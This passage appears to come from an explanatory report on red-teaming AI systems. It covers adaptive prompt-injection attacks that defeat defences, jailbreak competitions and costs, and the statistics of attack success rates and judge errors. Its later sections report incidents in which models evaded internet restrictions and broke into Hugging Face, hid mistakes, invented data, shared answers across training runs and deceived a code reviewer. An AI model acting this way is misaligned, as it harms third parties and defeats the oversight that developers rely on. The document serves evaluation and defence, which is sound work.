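| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
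| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard look perfect when judged by the fixed attack alone. PIGuard held up best against the adaptive attack, but with it in place the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did undefended. The contrast between the fixed and adaptive attacks was even starker for another model, GPT-5 Mini. With no added defence, it resisted the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive program succeeded in 75 per cent of cases.

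For example, an adaptive attacker got past Prompt Sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's request after any outside material to keep the model on that task. The attack, found by automated search, presented the malicious action as a step the agent must complete before it can do what the user wants. Repeating the request then does nothing to stop the attack, because the agent treats the malicious action as part of the request. Attacks also succeed more often when the search program has details of the defence. Against MELON, another defence, and with a different model, its success rate was 76 per cent without those details and 95 per cent with them.

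The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and gave the program the filters' confidence scores. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. They also left out agents that fix their whole plan before reading any outside material, because prompt injection nearly always fails against these in the scenarios used. Such agents can do fewer kinds of task, but their design lets them resist attacks without having to recognise them.

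### Comparing people with programs

A fair comparison of people and programs would use several measures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes counting the distinct confirmed failures found per hour and the threat categories they cover, then assessing how severe, new and repeatable the failures are. Studies that tested both people and programs have mostly counted successful attacks.

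*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of a website with 30 puzzles, such as getting a model to reveal protected information. Users who automated at least part of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked by hand. On some puzzles that required creative reasoning, manual users were about five times as fast when they succeeded. But users chose their own methods, and people who can write an attack program may well be better attackers even without one. The study also classed any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so persistence could explain some of the advantage.

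The October 2025 study of defences gave people and a program the same 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one of the more than 500 participants in an online competition succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent of them. This compares a crowd with a single run of the program, which might have done better with several fresh starts. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the program.

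Programs have since outperformed people in some tests. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its program GPT-Red had found successful prompt injections against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios in a rebuilt competition, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. It also attacked an AI agent that managed a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the live agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, order new stock and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

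Three months later, Anthropic compared an automated system with the best entries to its bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The task was to get past filters that block help with biological weapons. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, the system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the programmes had stayed open for weeks or months.

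Automated search is fast once someone has built the attacker. In tests by Song and colleagues, small trained attackers produced an attack in about a fifth of a second or less, whereas methods that repeatedly consult a commercial model took around three seconds. But building a strong attacker can be very expensive. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training. Few other organisations could afford that, and a small company with one product may do better to hire a specialist for a week.

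People and programs have complemented each other by finding different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss inputs that look unnatural but work very well, which programs can find if they have access to a model's internal values. Automated methods, however, had not come up with some human strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns. In the *AutoRedTeamer* experiments, attacks that the program invented were individually weaker than the best human-written ones, but adding them to the collection improved the overall results. More recent automated attackers may have closed part of this gap.

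These comparisons measure severity less than any other quality. Anthropic judged that its system's findings were, taken together, more substantial than those of the bounty participants, but that judgement covers only one kind of safeguard. A success rate can't show how serious the findings are, because a rude joke and a usable weapon design each count as one success. For the refund agent, a program could find a hundred ways to obtain £5 before it finds one that reveals a customer's address, unless someone has told it that the address matters more.

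### Public exercises and competitions

After the DEF CON exercise of 2023, public red-teaming also reached people who do not attend hacker conferences. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with public bodies in late 2024. The first was part of a pilot by NIST, the US standards institute, and was open online to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. Each product had a specific task, so ordinary users could understand what counted as a failure.

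The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, at a security conference in October 2024. Four companies submitted AI systems for office work, and the testers attacked them, looking for failures in six categories from NIST's list of risks from generative AI. They also gave NIST feedback on whether the list was useful for red-teaming.

The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for bias in nine countries and languages across the Asia-Pacific region and supplied data for new benchmarks. Local testers can recognise a slur or stereotype that an English-speaking team would not know to look for. Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises make up for the narrow membership of in-house teams and give smaller companies access to testing they could not otherwise arrange. They don't compare the public testers' findings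 with those of a developer's own staff, so it is unclear how much the wider membership adds. Companies are also recruiting more widely. Microsoft has set up an alliance with universities and regional experts, and *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents it as a way to identify emerging risks.

Prize competitions have increased the scale of the search. The security company Gray Swan has held 19 since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models, and has paid out more than $1 million. In its round of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. About 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded, and roughly a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for the most resistant model to 11.4 per cent for the least resistant.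 Because many people attack the models at the same time under the same rules, such a contest can compare how well models resist attackers who adapt, which a fixed test set cannot do.

Prizes also affect which attacks people look for. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues organised, whoever found the shortest successful prompt for a challenge won $200. This encouraged people to keep shortening attacks that already worked, and gave them little reason to look for more harmful ones. Gray Swan uses the attacks from its competitions in its benchmarks and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train models on them.

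## What the results say about the size of a risk

An attack success rate depends on what the testers count. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes a Gray Swan competition in which participants attacked 50 agents and got them to break their rules about once in every 25 chats. That is a success rate of about 4 per cent per chat, but 100 per cent per agent, because participants eventually got every agent to break its rules. Neither figure is the chance that an agent will do harm once customers are using it.

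### What goes into a success rate

The prompts, the number of attempts allowed, the judge and the definition of harm can each change the rate while the system under test stays the same.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reread 160 prompts that an earlier comparison of jailbreaks had treated as harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites charge their subscribers. Answering these would not break the AI companies' rules on any sensible reading. Of the ten prompts about political activities, one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, seven were borderline and two were harmless. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80 per cent for this category and concluded that jailbreaks easily defeated OpenAI's ban, but many of those successes may have been acceptable answers.

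The number of attempts per request can affect the result even more. Another study reported that its new attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests, against 31 per cent for an older attack. The new attack generated 392 answers to each request, and a scoring program picked the most harmful one for the judge. The older attack generated one answer per request. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 tries have a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one.

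Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the 160 prompts to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random. For 83 per cent of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison had scored 88 per cent on this model, though with a different judge. The harmless prompts in the set probably inflate both figures, but the small gap suggests that much of the jailbreak's success came from repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues want anyone who presents a new jailbreak to show that it works better than repeating the unaltered prompts.

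Attack success rates also change when the attacker can hold a conversation. When Cisco tested 15 commercial models, success rates ranged from 2 to 65 per cent with a single message and from 8 to 88 per cent over several. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports that the two tests ranked the models in different orders. A company that bought the model with the best single-message score might therefore not get the one that best withstands a persistent attacker.

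A definition of harm can be precise but useless, such as Chouldechova and colleagues' example of counting every answer that contains the word "hibiscus". *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a stricter rule from the testing company Scale, under which an answer is a violation if it serves an attack and is specific enough to act on. In September 2026 Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The worst, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), gave violating answers to 44 per cent of them. The closed models all stayed under 16 per cent, and the best two under 1 per cent. A rule that counted every explanation of how ransomware works would have given higher figures, but many of the extra violations would have been answers that defenders need.

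### When a comparison is fair

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates are often flawed in the same way as comparing survival two years after a new treatment with survival three years after an old one. They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities that would be worth comparing even if the measurements were perfect. Comparing the best of 392 answers with a single answer fails this condition, and testing more prompts would not help. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to measure. The prompts about dating apps fail this second condition.

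To check the conditions, testers need a more exact threat model than most studies provide. It should state what counts as a successful attack, what attackers can do, which harmful goals they have and how common each goal is. The test prompts are then a sample of those goals, and the judge is a proxy for the definition of success.

A comparison between two systems can be unfair even when the same judge scores both. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers. With the first system, it catches 76 per cent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the harmless ones. With the second, it catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent. The reported attack success rates are therefore 46 and 60 per cent, although the systems are equally safe. A similar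 problem has occurred in practice with an older Claude model, which had a way of answering safely that two judges often mistook for harm. This was rare with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

Their argument does not apply to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure. It also matters less for large differences than for small ones. Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against misuse for chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026 the chemical figure was 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. Using the single-attempt rate for every model avoids the mismatch in the Llama study. But if the judge wrongly flagged one more answer in a hundred from one model than from another,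 that error alone could explain the gap between the two GPT models, though not the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

### Many attempts on one agent

Suppose that a request for another customer's address gets past the online shop's agent with probability *p* = 0.2 per cent. If attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

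1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A program could send that many messages in an afternoon. If the shop locked each account after 20 suspicious messages, the chance would fall to about 4 per cent per account. However, the attacker could open more accounts.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier failures make no difference, which is rarely true of real attacks. Suppose there are 100 kinds of attack, of which one works a fifth of the time and the others never work. The average success rate is still 0.2 per cent. An attacker who picks one kind at random and repeats it 500 times has only a 1 per cent chance of getting the address, because they have probably picked a useless one. An attacker who picks again at random before each attempt has a 63 per cent chance. Someone who reads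 the agent's replies and drops the attacks that seem useless may do better still.

Gray Swan's November competition shows how much an attempt's chance of success can vary. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, and 2.8 per cent of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, anyone who made 200 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Yet about three quarters of participants never did, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 successes each. Many of those who failed probably gave up early, but skill and the choice of target must also have mattered. An average over all participants is therefore a poor guide to what one capable attacker can do.

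### What a test without failures can show

Now suppose the shop tests the agent on 1,000 randomly chosen customer conversations and finds no leaked address. The true failure rate could still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.3 per cent

After *n* clean trials, the upper bound on the leak rate is roughly 3/*n*. If the shop's agent handles a million conversations a year, the test result is compatible with up to 3,000 leaks a year. The real number may be zero, but the shop would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one leak in a million conversations.

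This calculation assumes that the test conversations are independent and randomly sampled from those the agent will face, and that the judge recognises every leak. If the judge misses a tenth of the leaks, the bound rises to 0.33 per cent. A sample of ordinary customers causes a worse problem, since it may include nobody trying to find a former partner. The bound would then apply to accidental leaks but would not apply to the attack that worried the shop.

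Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If a model's harm rate is either 1 or 0.5 per cent, passing AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, without a failure cuts the odds in favour of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same result cuts the odds by less than a quarter. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower is half that, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not halve the odds. Kaur concludes that present benchmarks are adequate for common harms, and that developers need other kinds of evidence for rare catastrophic ones.

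Kaur also finds that for common harms a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so even a result with only one failure favours the lower rate. But one repeatable success is enough to show that a model can produce a working weapon design, which no number of clean trials could rule out.

Skilled attackers can get much more evidence from each test than a fixed benchmark can. If a red team would break 90 per cent of unsafe systems but only 10 per cent of safe ones, its failure to break a system cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. If the team would also break 90 per cent of safe systems, its failure would be no evidence of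 safety. These percentages are illustrative, and few teams know their own. The shop could estimate how often its team breaks unsafe systems by planting known flaws in copies of its agent and counting how many the team finds.

### When the judge makes mistakes

For the third calculation, suppose that 0.5 per cent of the agent's outputs are truly harmful. The judge catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 50 are harmful and the judge catches 45. It also flags 199 of the 9,950 harmless outputs, which makes 244 in all:

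0.90 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 99.5% ≈ 2.4%

The reported rate is almost five times the true rate, and more than four out of five flagged outputs are harmless. When harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber real failures even if the judge is right about 98 per cent of the time.

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can calculate the true rate from the reported one. The true rate is the reported rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that is (2.44 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 0.5 per cent again. But a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the judge in fact wrongly flags 2.4 per cent of harmless outputs, rather than 2 per cent, the true rate is only about 0.05 per cent.

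The error rates also have to be measured on outputs like those in the test. An attacking program can break this assumption by finding outputs that fool the judge, as happened with the program that repeated a phrase to raise its score. The shop's staff could read all 244 flagged outputs and discard the false alarms, but to find the five harmful outputs the judge missed, they would have to search the other 9,756.

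### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer may test a model on a few thousand messages and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that a small test will miss. They estimate the chance that each test message draws a particular harmful output, either by sending the message many times or by reading the probabilities that the model calculates. They study how the highest of these chances rises with the number of messages.

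Suppose the shop tests 1,000 messages that ask for an address. The best one works once in 1,000 times (10⁻³), and the tenth best once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The tenth best of 1,000 is roughly what one would expect as the best of 100. Jones and colleagues found that the size of the exponent tends to shrink by a fixed proportion each time the number of messages grows tenfold. Here it shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, so the next values are 2.25 and about 1.69:

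| Number of messages | Chance that the best message works |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 49 |

The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values, not just two. The general formula is −log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ, where *Q*(*n*) is the chance for the best of *n* messages, and *C* and *k* are estimated from the test.

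Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 messages to forecast the highest chance among 90,000 messages, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but with a forecast of 1 in 50, the true value could be anywhere from 1 in 5 to 1 in 500. Across all their settings, the forecast was too low about a third of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method.

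The forecasts assume that later messages come from the same source as the test messages. Jones and colleagues generated both by giving a language model the same instruction, so the assumption held by design. The assumption no longer holds when someone sees an attack fail and invents a new one. If the shop's staff had tested only typed messages, their forecast would not cover a customer who hides instructions in a photo.

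How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many messages as in the test, because a larger check would have cost too much. They expect the method to work for billions of messages, but going from 1,000 messages to a billion is a millionfold increase. Most of their tests also measured only the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. In a smaller experiment, they generated whole answers and looked for the keyword anywhere in them. Those forecasts were right in 75 per cent of cases about whether the most effective message would produce the keyword more than half the time. Neither kind of test checked whether someone could follow the instructions successfully.

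### The cost of breaking a safeguard

A success rate does not show how much effort an attacker needs, so some testers measure money or working time. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to break four leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. These included a persona for the model, a fictitious technical manual with gaps to fill in, and simple ciphers. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

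The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per field. If it worked at least half the time, they tried it on 24 other requests, and if it passed again, they tried it on the full set of 72.

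| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

A cost is easier to relate to a threat model than a percentage is, since almost any attacker can afford $58. The $14,200 figure is a zero-failure bound expressed in money. If 1,000 random attacks contain no universal jailbreak, such jailbreaks must be rare in the collection, and a random search will probably take a long time to find one. However, the bound applies only to searches of this collection. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to their target, the kind that defeated most published defences in the October 2025 study. A skilled attacker using such a method might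 spend much less than $14,200, or might never succeed.

The dollar figures also depend on how they are calculated. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5. A second calculation in the technical report discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. It gives $206 for an attacker who screens attacks cheaply first and $954 for one who tests each attack in full. The order of the models stays the same. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so the launch post warns against reading them as market prices.

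FAR.AI's staff checked the automated judge against 600 answers that they had labelled by hand. It wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless answers and missed 23.6 per cent of the harmful ones. The misses matter more than the false alarms because an attack had to score 75 per cent to count as universal. At these error rates, an attack that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score only about 69 per cent. In biology, the judge missed a third of the harmful answers, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The judge's misses may partly explain that result, but they did not make a positive result impossible, since ten of the expert's attacks passed the mark in biology against Grok 4.3, an earlier model.

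The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long experts need to jailbreak a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed for two models released six months apart. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that jailbreaking the latest models took about 30 minutes for some companies' models and five hours for others'. Companies had concentrated on preventing certain kinds of misuse, and some requests outside those areas took the speaker's team only about 10 minutes.

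The time needed to find a jailbreak depends on the experts and their tools. Automated attackers now outperform people in some tests, so a jailbreak that takes a person five hours to find may cost little in computing. Hours and dollars also measure only the effort of finding a jailbreak the first time. Once someone posts a working one on a forum, others can copy it for free until the developer blocks it.

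### From a success rate to a risk

The shop's testers got 9 refunds in 60 runs with the doctored photo, a success rate of 15 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 26 per cent. For orders worth £80, the expected monthly loss is

number of attempts × 0.15 × £80

If 20 dishonest customers try the trick once each, the shop loses about £240. If the trick spreads online and there are 5,000 attempts, it loses about £60,000. More testing could narrow the range for the success rate, which spans a factor of about three. But the number of attempts differs by a factor of 250 between the two cases, and the red team cannot find out that number by attacking the agent. To estimate it, the shop would have to look at its fraud records and what people are sharing on forums.

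The risk from the leaked address is harder to estimate. The shop would need to know how many of its customers are hiding from someone, how many of the people looking for them would think to ask the agent, and what those people would do with the address. The shop has no records of this, and the most serious outcome may be too rare to appear in any records it did keep.

To turn a harmful answer about weapons into an attack, a person needs the intention, materials, equipment and practical skill, and has to avoid getting caught. FAR.AI's tests required detailed, usable-looking answers but did not check whether they were correct or gave the attacker any advantage. The UK AI Security Institute studied a later step by asking people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions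 compared with those who had only the internet. This is better evidence of danger than a jailbreak rate, but feasible instructions are still some way from a successful experiment, let alone an attack. In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) consider existing tests reliable for measuring a model's knowledge and the help it gives, but argue that measures of real-world risk are still missing.

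The risk from one model's failure also depends on what else attackers can use. If a closed model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the attacker can turn to the open-weight model that complied with 44 per cent of Scale's prompts. The refusal therefore prevents less harm than one might infer from the success rates, and it may deny a defender useful help. Oathout and colleagues say that most people who ask AI models for security help are developers, students and defenders. If an attack needs the abilities of the best models, the risk depends most on which of those few has the weakest safeguard, which is FAR.AI's reason for testing them side by side.

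Some testers grade the severity of each finding, which captures a little more of this information. Scale's graders judge the request before they read the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then judge how much the user would still have to supply to cause harm. They rate working scanning software as a medium-level finding if the user asked to check their own code, and as a critical one if the user named a victim. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. Such grades help a developer decide what to fix first, but they do not estimate the expected harm.

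## Testing during design, training and internal use

The online shop attacked a working copy of its agent and found that a doctored photo could produce a refund. The attack worked because the refund program never checks the courier's record, a weakness that was already in the design. The shop now has to rewrite a program that its staff and customers rely on, whereas at the design stage it would have had to redraw part of a diagram.

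### Seven stages from inception to retirement

Majumdar and colleagues divide a system's life into inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement, and propose questions for a red team to ask at each stage. During the first four there is no finished product to attack, so the team mostly reads plans, questions people and tests separate parts. The table adapts some of these questions to the shop's agent, with invented findings.

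| Stage | Question | Possible finding | Still cheap to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Does this job need AI, and what must the system never do? | Most refund requests follow a fixed rule that a web form could apply. Nobody has written down that the agent must never reveal an address. | Whether to build the agent, and which jobs to give it |
| Design | How could people game the system, and what happens if one part misbehaves? | The refund program trusts every request from the agent. The agent can read all customers' addresses but rarely needs them. | The agent's permissions, the refund limit and the points where a person must approve |
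| Data | Whom do the data leave out, and what could someone learn by combining them? | The sample conversations include no customers who write poor English. Delivery times and order notes together show where a customer has moved. | Which records the agent can search and which examples it learns from |
| Development | Which outside components does the system need, and where could someone interfere with it? | The software that opens photos is out of date. Any program on the shop's network can request a refund. | The choice of components and the link between the agent and the refund program |

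Permissions are the clearest example of why timing matters. Before any code exists, the shop can simply decide not to give the agent access to addresses. A year after launch, programmers would first have to find every feature that uses an address, and some customers would lose a service they liked. Majumdar and colleagues want designers to build in monitoring and human control from the start for the same reason. Other choices stay easy to change for much longer. The shop can rewrite the agent's standing instructions at any time, so it has less need to perfect them early.

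An early review cannot measure how often an attack will work. Reading the design would have exposed the unchecked refunds, but testers had to run the agent to find that the photo worked in 15 per cent of runs. A review of plans can also produce a long list of possible problems with no evidence about which ones matter. Majumdar and colleagues do not measure how many failures early questioning prevents, so their case rests mainly on reasoning and experience in computer security. They also acknowledge that security methods may not transfer fully to AI, because its behaviour varies from run to run.

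At deployment, they want red teams to test whether a failed update leaves the system partly working or brings it down completely. During maintenance, the team checks whether monitoring would detect a slow decline in the system's behaviour, and whether staff have stopped reading alerts because so many are false. Retirement also needs testing because conversations containing customers' addresses may remain in backups after the shop switches off its agent, and the returns department may still depend on a program that waits for the agent's approval.

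### What a partly trained model can show

A company that trains its own model can test checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. A checkpoint's success on a dangerous task is informative at any stage. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats such a success as a lower bound on what the system can do. It is less clear how far the ability extends to other settings. Still, if a half-trained model finds a serious security hole in real software, its developer has good reason to prepare for a finished model that can do the same.

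Failure is harder to interpret, because a checkpoint may fail only because it does not yet follow instructions well. Later training may correct that without teaching it anything new about hacking. Safeguards are even harder to judge early, since developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of training. An attack success rate measured before then describes a model with hardly any safeguards. It can show what the safeguards will need to prevent, but not whether they will work.

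Testers can interact directly with existing models but can only infer what future ones will do, as *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out. Suppose three successive checkpoints solve 1, 3 and 9 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The next checkpoint will solve 15 per cent if the last gain of 6 points repeats, or 27 per cent if the rate triples again. Testers cannot tell from these three results which forecast is right, and either could be wrong if the developer changes the training method or gives the model better tools.

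Developers can also train smaller models first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold that August while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. Smaller runs cost less and carry less risk, but they cannot reveal behaviour that appears only in more capable models.

Early results can justify precautions even when they cannot support a precise forecast. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from preliminary evidence that Astra, a family of models it was still developing, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.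 The company was already monitoring training and evaluations in which its strongest models used tools, and it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

A result can also go out of date quickly. If a test takes a month and the model changes every week, the report will describe a version that has since been replaced. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that developers now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The company therefore uses automated tests to keep up and reserves detailed expert study for some questions.

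### Why attention moved to internal use in 2026

Outside evaluators have mostly tested leading models shortly before release, with the same kind of access that customers have. By then the developer's staff may have worked with the model for weeks or months. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical tasks and use them to automate parts of AI research. An internal agent may have access to code and computers that customers can't reach. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applied its risk process to released models and only in some cases to internal ones, where the risk came from the model getting around oversight.

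Two months later, news broke that OpenAI models had got around restrictions on internet access during an internal test and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They accessed a limited amount of private data. OpenAI called it the most severe incident of its kind that its models had caused. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises six more incidents that the company disclosed in September, the earliest from the previous October. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data. In another case, models in supposedly separate training exercises exchanged answers through a shared internal system. Agents also put files on public websites, in one case despite instructions to use only local files.

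Many security experts said that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, accepted part of this criticism, saying that the company had lacked sufficient controls but that its models had also improved faster than expected. If the main problem was an open network connection, an ordinary security test could have found it without studying the model. But if models are getting better at finding ways around controls, a test that an environment passed last year now offers little reassurance.

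The threat model needs to treat the developer's own model, which already runs on the company's computers, as an adversary. A red team can play the model's part by trying to leave the test environment or escape the monitoring. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly to red-team its research environments. It also isolated risky work more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

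Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A red team could test this procedure by staging a harmless violation and timing the response. This could also reveal weaknesses that testing the model would not, such as an alert reaching nobody on a Sunday.

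OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI treats this as a long-term aim and admits that matching those industries' rigour will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

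Red-teaming could supply some of the evidence for a safety case. If skilled testers fail to escape from a training environment, that supports the claim that the environment will contain a model. But anyone making this argument would also need to show that the testers would probably have found a way out if one existed, and that the next model will not be much better at escaping than the testers are.

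The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took a similar view in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a statement of 12 October. It warned that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now arose earlier, during development. AISI offered to work with developers on good practice that could later inform formal standards, rather than trying to impose requirements on them. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed weak controls on internal use, training and containment among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

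*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, also proposes a minimum period of testing before internal use. It would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90, since problems that involve memory, long tasks or many agents may take time to appear. The developer would first send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the exact checkpoint, so that it could not test one model and use another. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency.

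The developer could continue training during the wait, because the author fears that a ban would give companies a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. However, some of OpenAI's incidents happened during training, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, which the proposal would also allow. A waiting period would limit how far an untested model spreads through a company, but the developer would still need strong controls from the first day of training.

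### How a safety test caused an incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's research systems. They found that agents in a hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were careful.

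The test took place in cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models for a total of 122 attempts to compare a new range with an existing one. It allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do at their best. Both choices were common in such testing. Because the open connection was part of the test environment, the agents did not break out.

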